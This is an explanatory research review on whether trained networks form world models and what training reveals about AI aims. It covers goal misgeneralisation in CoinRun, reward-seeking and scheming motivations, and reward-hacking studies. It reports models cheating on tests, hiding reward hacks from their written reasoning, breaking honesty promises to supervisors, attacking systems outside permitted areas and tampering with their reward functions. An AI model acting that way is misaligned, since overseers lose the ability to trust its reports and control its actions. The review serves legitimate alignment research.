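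Suppose that pools of water have six equally common levels of salt, and that drinking from them is worth 0, 2, 6, 6, 2 and 0 to an animal, from the least salty to the most. The animal can perceive only two categories and repeatedly chooses between two random pools. If it perceives whether a pool has little salt (levels 1 to 3) or a lot (levels 4 to 6), both categories are worth 2.67 on average, so its perception does not help it choose. If it instead perceives whether the level is medium (3 or 4) or extreme, it gets an average of 3.78 per choice and will have more offspring, even though it cannot tell fresh water from brine.

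According to Dalla Riva, Hoffman and colleagues (2015) showed that selection for a single task usually favours inaccurate perception of this kind, while Berke and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in simulations with many tasks. Berke and colleagues' argument depends on an animal having many goals but only one perceptual system.

Suppose the animal at the pools also has to find the sea. For drinking, it needs to separate three groups of salt levels (1 and 6, 2 and 5, 3 and 4). For finding the sea, it needs to know whether the water is on the saltier or the fresher side, which means separating levels 1 to 3 from levels 4 to 6. Neither task alone requires it to distinguish all six levels, but the two together do.

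Hoffman's comparison with icons partly holds despite this objection. An animal could distinguish all six levels with six arbitrary sensations that do not resemble amounts of salt. The simulations with many tasks support the claim that perception preserves useful distinctions, which is weaker than the claim that things are as they appear.

Dalla Riva calls a representation "ecologically veridical" if it keeps apart all the states that some task distinguishes, even if it merges others. To test how training affects these distinctions, Dalla Riva trained small language models on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. A fraction of the training code kept its brackets, and the rest had none. Dalla Riva then tested whether the models predicted new code better when its brackets were balanced than when they were rearranged.

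| Share of training code with brackets | Advantage of balanced code (difference in prediction loss) |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.002 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 100% | 0.78 |

Dalla Riva also evolved a population of models for 25 generations, more often copying the models that scored best on the test. The average share of code with brackets rose from 47 to 89 percent.

These results agree with the theory but barely test it. A model that has never seen a bracket could not have learned how brackets work, and evolution favoured brackets because the experimenter rewarded models for recognising them. Rearranging brackets also disrupts short patterns, such as which words usually follow an opening bracket, so a model could pass without tracking whether the brackets balance. A stricter test would train two models on text with equally many brackets, but make balance useful for prediction in only one of the training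 sets.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

If success required an accurate model, a network that gives excellent directions should have an accurate internal street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using transformers trained on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route was a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and the networks never saw a map. The researchers' version of the city has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street.

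The networks scored well on the usual measures of whether they had learned the city. At least 96 percent of their routes were possible. The network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest available route 97 percent of the time. A linear probe could recover the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used two stricter tests, which they called compression and distinction. In the compression test, the network should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. In the distinction test, two routes lead to different places, and if a continuation is possible from just one of those places, the network should allow it only after the route that leads there. They also tested the networks with detours, sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still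 left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Possible routes without detours | With detours at 10% of turns | With detours at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. The maps contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added errors to routes from the real map at the same rate as the network's errors, they could reconstruct a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not explain the impossible streets.

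The best-known of these strange maps came from the network trained on random walks, which coped best with detours, so an incoherent map did not always lead to failure. That network could distinguish different places almost perfectly, but it often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. A driver with this problem might know every street but fail to recognise an intersection when approaching it from a new direction.

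### The inductive bias probe

A network may also contain a good model but not use it when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called the inductive bias probe. The probe relies on the fact that a few examples never determine how to treat new cases, so every learner has to extrapolate. The kinds of rules a learner tends to adopt are its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should tend to adopt rules that depend on the state of that world.

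One test used a walker that moves left or right along a line of five positions, starting at the left end. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2.

1. Choose the world model to test. It specifies which state each input leads to, here the walker's position.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small set of labelled sequences. Repeat this with new labels. The researchers made 100 sets of 100 examples.
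3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each set, which means training it a little further on those examples.
4. Ask all the copies to label new sequences. Two sequences that end at the same position should get the same label from each copy. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels.
5. For worlds with continuous states, such as planets in motion, measure how well the prediction for one input predicts that for another. Compare the result with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state.

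In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance. But fine-tuned copies of the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities.

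The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which should be proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), and none was close to Newton's law. When given the oracle's predictions instead, the program found the right law each time.

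The network did not apply Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues describe it as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample, but all five sets of predictions came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. That function may be too irregular for any short formula, so the five formulas could be poor fits to it.

A stronger objection is that the training task did not require this law. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever the planet's mass, and in these simulations the planets did not attract one another. A perfect predictor could therefore ignore the planets' masses, although the force depends on them. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the true force at two points on each test orbit, so it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses,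 whose motion does reveal the masses, and that network also did poorly.

Even so, that network could have predicted the motion without using forces. Johannes Kepler predicted planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained the orbits with gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this history to distinguish models that predict what happens next from models that capture why it happens, and treats the reason for the transformer's failure as an open question. The network's design may be part of the reason. According to Vafa and colleagues, an earlier study used a network with Newton's laws of motion built in to recover the law of gravitation from orbits.

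The researchers also applied the probe to networks trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks nearly always chose legal moves, but the fine-tuned copies tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. On the scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.46 at separating such boards and 0.63 at separating boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right legal moves.

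Other results from the same study suggest that training on moves taught the networks more about the board than the probe detected. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to predict which player had more pieces. A transformer pretrained on Othello moves was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one without this pretraining. Yet the pretrained transformer did no better than the other on the probe. Apparently, a network can contain information that helps it learn new tasks but not rely on that information when it has only 100 examples.

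### How varied were the tasks, and how good was the performance?

The theorems and the failures are compatible, because the networks that failed did not meet the theorems' conditions. Vafa and colleagues proved that a network recovers the rules of its world if it always predicts exactly which next moves are legal, but almost perfect prediction guarantees far less. They imagine Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game. The program succeeds because the test is easy, and for the same reason the theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals.

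The taxi networks show the effect of variety in training data. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so training on such routes did little to teach networks how to recover from one. The theorem requires good performance on many kinds of goals, and a network that completes 8 percent of its trips when a route always exists is far from that. The network trained on random walks, which go everywhere, could recover. It also had far more training data, but this is probably not the main reason. The network trained on altered street lengths had ten times as many routes as the one trained on ordinary shortest routes, and it handled detours no better. In the Othello experiments of 2024, a network trained on randomly generated games likewise passed the tests of compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did poorly.

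The transformer trained on orbits was very accurate but had only one task. It took no actions and pursued no goals, so the theorem about agents does not apply to it. Dalla Riva's theorem about prediction does apply, but it requires a system to make only those distinctions that improve its predictions in training, which may not include something as basic as a planet's mass.

Even after varied training, a system may fail to use what it has learned. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly failed to fill in the missing forces, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The test was small and newer models might pass it, but it shows that a system that can state a law may not recognise where it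 applies.

If variety explains the failure, changing the training task should change the result. Researchers could make the simulated planets attract one another strongly enough to affect their orbits. Each planet's mass would then help predict where the others go, and a network trained on these orbits should do better on the probe than one trained on planets that don't attract each other. If it predicted the orbits equally well but still failed to distinguish planets of different masses, variety alone would not explain the failure.

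## What does a training environment show about what an AI system aims at?

Richens and colleagues could infer an agent's world model from its choices because they assumed that the agent pursues the goals it is given. Training does not guarantee that a system will do so. Systems with different aims can earn the same reward in training and behave differently afterwards, so developers who know the reward may not know which aim their system has acquired. Here, "aims at something" means only that the system's actions tend to bring it about in many different situations.

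### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but the rest of the level varied. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

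The agents kept their skills but used them for a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Counting coins alone can hide the problem, since an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

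To test whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. But the network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and the coin had no discernible effect on them, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

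More varied training helped. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variety. They kept heading for that corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area around it during training.

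In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Seeking yellow objects and seeking lines would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour must come from the network and how it learns.

### Does training on reward produce systems that seek reward?

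One view is that capable systems will come to pursue reward itself. A system can do well in almost any training task if it works out what its grader (the process that scores its output) will reward, whereas a habit such as moving right helps in only a few tasks.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that trained systems will mainly value things that accompanied reward in training, and will value reward itself weakly if at all. Reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to recur. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that made it recognise and pick up rubbish. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to press buttons.

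Turner argued that although training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not generally aim to maximise their number of descendants.

Turner's argument is weaker for language models. They are trained on text about tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already produce reasoning about how to satisfy a grader, and reward can strengthen that reasoning. Turner acknowledged that the essay had not analysed systems that start from a language model.

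Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat these views as predictions about which motivations training will select. They draw a diagram of how a system's actions affect its reward and how reward affects what survives training. They then ask how much the actions each motivation produces would cause training to preserve it. A motivation also needs a reasonable chance of arising, which depends partly on its simplicity and the text the model has already learned from.

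Suppose, as a simplification, that a motivation's influence grows in proportion to e<sup>*nr*</sup>, where *r* is the average reward it earns and *n* is the amount of training. Reward-seeking earns 1, and the aim the developers intended earns 0.95, because a few faulty tests reward cheating. If the intended aim starts with ten times as much influence, it is still ahead by 3.7 to 1 when *n* is 20, but reward-seeking is ahead by about 15 to 1 when *n* is 100. A small flaw in the reward may therefore matter little until training has gone on for a long time.

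Models with different motivations can do about equally well in training. One way for developers to distinguish these motivations is to credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test".

| Motivation | Why training would favour it | Likely behaviour after training | Response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking reward | Reward determines what training strengthens | Still does what would earn reward | Accepts the offer |
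| Scheming (pursuing a long-term aim that requires influence after training) | Earning reward preserves that influence | Tries to gain power | Probably refuses, to avoid detection |
| A mixture of narrow aims and habits | Each earns reward in some tasks | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture |
| The aim the developers intended | It earns reward wherever the reward matches their intentions | Does what they intended | Refuses |

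Turner's view predicts something like the mixture. An honest test could identify a reward-seeker, but if a model refused, the test would not show whether it has the intended aim or is scheming.

The model shares a weakness with theories that choose a prior to fit the behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behaviour as a collection of urges to do exactly what the system did. A proposed motivation is therefore informative only if it predicts behaviour in new situations. Their model also ignores the order of events in training. For example, if training penalises a crude form of cheating early, the system may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the original model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own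 aims, which might matter more than selection.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for reward-seeking in language models. Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable, because a model may recognise the test and do what it expects the evaluators to approve of. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training instead:

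1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If the model follows the grader, each copy should do what its own documents describe the grader as rewarding.

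The documents need to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because in earlier trials they described only one party's preference and models inferred that the other parties shared it.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to either break a promise of honesty to its supervisor or leave the work unfinished. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. When the preferences were swapped, it did so 9 percent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed little.

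This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend more on what it believes a grader rewards. It counts against a strong version of Turner's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. A schemer that satisfies graders to keep its influence could produce the same results, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both kinds of model as reward-seeking.

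The method may also be slightly biased towards finding that a model aims to please the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. But according to a reader's comment on the online summary, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the model trained to please users showed no clear preference for them over the grader on three of four broader sets of tasks.

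### The same reward can generalise differently

Language models often earn reward by cheating, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers call this reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its effects by training a model in coding environments the company used to train its real products. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes the result as strong and consistent misalignment that went beyond the coding tasks.

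The prompt's framing of the cheating made a difference. When training rewards cheating that the instructions imply is unacceptable, the model learns to do something its developers don't want, but if the instructions permit cheating, it counts as doing what the model was told. Permitting it in this way is called inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies, including the Anthropic one, in which it partly prevented the wider misalignment, though they note that it can still have undesirable effects.

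The reward alone therefore cannot predict what a model will do elsewhere. Two training runs can reward exactly the same cheating and produce models that later behave differently, because the prompts, which are also part of the training environment, gave the cheating a different meaning in each run. An investigator who had only the reward function and a record of the rewarded actions could not tell the two runs apart.

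Later studies also found different kinds of generalisation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in new environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model at Anthropic in 80 production environments where cheating was possible. In simulated security tests, the model attacked computer systems outside the permitted area to obtain the answers, which it had never done before this training, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Yet it appeared aligned in tests that lacked a clear grader or a harmful way to earn a high reward, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

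This pattern fits a model that seeks reward within each task better than one with a general tendency to do harm. It also shows how ordinary tests can miss such an aim, because a reward-seeker and a model with the intended aim may behave the same way when a test has no grader to satisfy.

The documents a model was trained on may explain some of the differences between these studies. The November 2025 experiment included training on specially written documents, while the study that found no broad misalignment used only reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing whether the model Claude cheats could make it cheat more or less, even though the documents contained no examples of cheating to copy.

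### Intended and actual training pressure

The inferences so far assume that researchers know what training rewarded. Developers usually know what they meant to reward, but training may have rewarded something else. If a programming task includes a faulty test, training favours code that passes the test over correct code. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a system with the intended aim then earns less reward than systems with some other aims, even if the intended aim matches the reward everywhere else.

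People can also reward the wrong thing because they believe it will lead to what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they think will lead to it. For example, a manager who wants satisfied customers might reward short phone calls, believing that customers like them. Training would then favour hanging up on customers, even though that would make them less satisfied.

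Agents can make a similar substitution even when the reward is specified correctly. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. In tests where keys were twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Someone watching might conclude that the trainers had rewarded it for collecting keys.

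Training can also act on the wrong part of a model's output. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small experimental run in which training also acted on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in that reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

### Recovering the reward from behaviour

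If the written reward is an unreliable guide, researchers could try to use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward the model actually pursues from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues connect their results to two known limits of that method. Some rewards differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, such as their scale. Others would lead to different behaviour, but only in situations the observer has not seen. For example, no amount of watching the CoinRun agent in its training levels would show whether it was after the coin or the end of the level.

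Language models offer an advantage, because researchers can compare a model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. Training often penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. If training with such a penalty reaches its optimum, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* becomes

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y*|*x*) = *p*<sub>old</sub>(*y*|*x*) × e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*</sup>/*Z*(*x*),

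where *r* is the reward, *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that a model at first cheats on half of its attempts at a task, and after training cheats on 80 percent of them. The odds of cheating have risen from 1 to 4, so with *β* = 1 the reward for cheating must have been higher by log 4, or about 1.39. But the rewards could have been 1.39 and 0, or 11.39 and 10. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, analyses a special case of such updates and reaches the same conclusion, that changes in behaviour determine relative incentives but not absolute rewards.

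Even a perfect estimate of these differences would describe what training rewarded, not what the model aims at. The calculation gives 1.39 whether the model cheats to please its grader or because cheating has become a habit in that kind of task. To learn more about a model's aims, researchers need evidence from situations where the possible aims conflict.

*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes a related method called inverse constitution learning. Some developers write a "constitution", a list of principles for a model to follow. The method would reconstruct the principles a model follows in practice, using its internal activity and explanations as well as its behaviour. A list of principles would be easier to read than a table of rewards, but different lists could still fit the same evidence.

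### Predicting generalisation from data and internal structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of behaviour will not be enough for this problem. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new conditions. Most alignment methods change the training data, which affects behaviour only through the structures that form inside the network. The paper therefore calls for a science that explains how patterns in data produce internal structure and how that structure determines generalisation.

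One of their reasons is that a network might not learn the intended behaviour even if the data make it the single best solution. They use a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in systems such as neural networks. Suppose that a simple solution *S* makes slightly worse predictions than an accurate but complicated solution *A*. After *n* examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers *S* to *A* by roughly

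log[*P*(*S*)/*P*(*A*)] ≈ *b* log *n* − *an*,

where *a* is how much worse *S* predicts each example, on average, and *b* is how much more complex *A* is. The complexity advantage grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so the accurate solution wins eventually. If *a* is 0.001 and *b* is 10, this takes about 117,000 examples. If *a* is 0.0001, because the two solutions differ only in rare cases, it takes about 1.4 million. "Move right" could be such a simple solution when only a few training levels have the coin elsewhere.

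The theorem is about Bayesian learning, and networks learn differently. Even so, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which transformers moved from the simple solution to the accurate one on Raventós and colleagues' regression task. Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because the agent's actions affect which data it sees. For example, an agent that always runs right may rarely see what happens when it turns back.

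They propose developing methods for reading a network's structure (interpretability) and for choosing data that produce the structure developers want ("patterning"). One objection is that trial and error has worked well so far. They reply that engineers also built early steam engines this way, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures and temperatures. Another objection is that such understanding may be impossible for large networks. They accept that the level of understanding needed for safety could be out of reach, but think recent progress in interpretability makes the attempt worthwhile.

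In 2026, researchers made progress in predicting the structure of a network's representations from its training data. For example, Karkada and colleagues used word counts to predict that the months would be arranged in a circle. Such studies concern what networks represent, though, and do not predict what an agent will aim at.

Researchers have begun to study how internal structure affects behaviour in large models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Fable 5 was reasoning about graders without mentioning them in its written reasoning, and that these signs became more common during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this internal activity, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Most of the changes were superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders reward, according to passages from Anthropic's report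 quoted in the comment on the online summary. Making the training environments look more like real use also changed some of the model's coding habits, but it only modestly reduced the model's awareness of graders, so this awareness cannot be the only cause of those habits.
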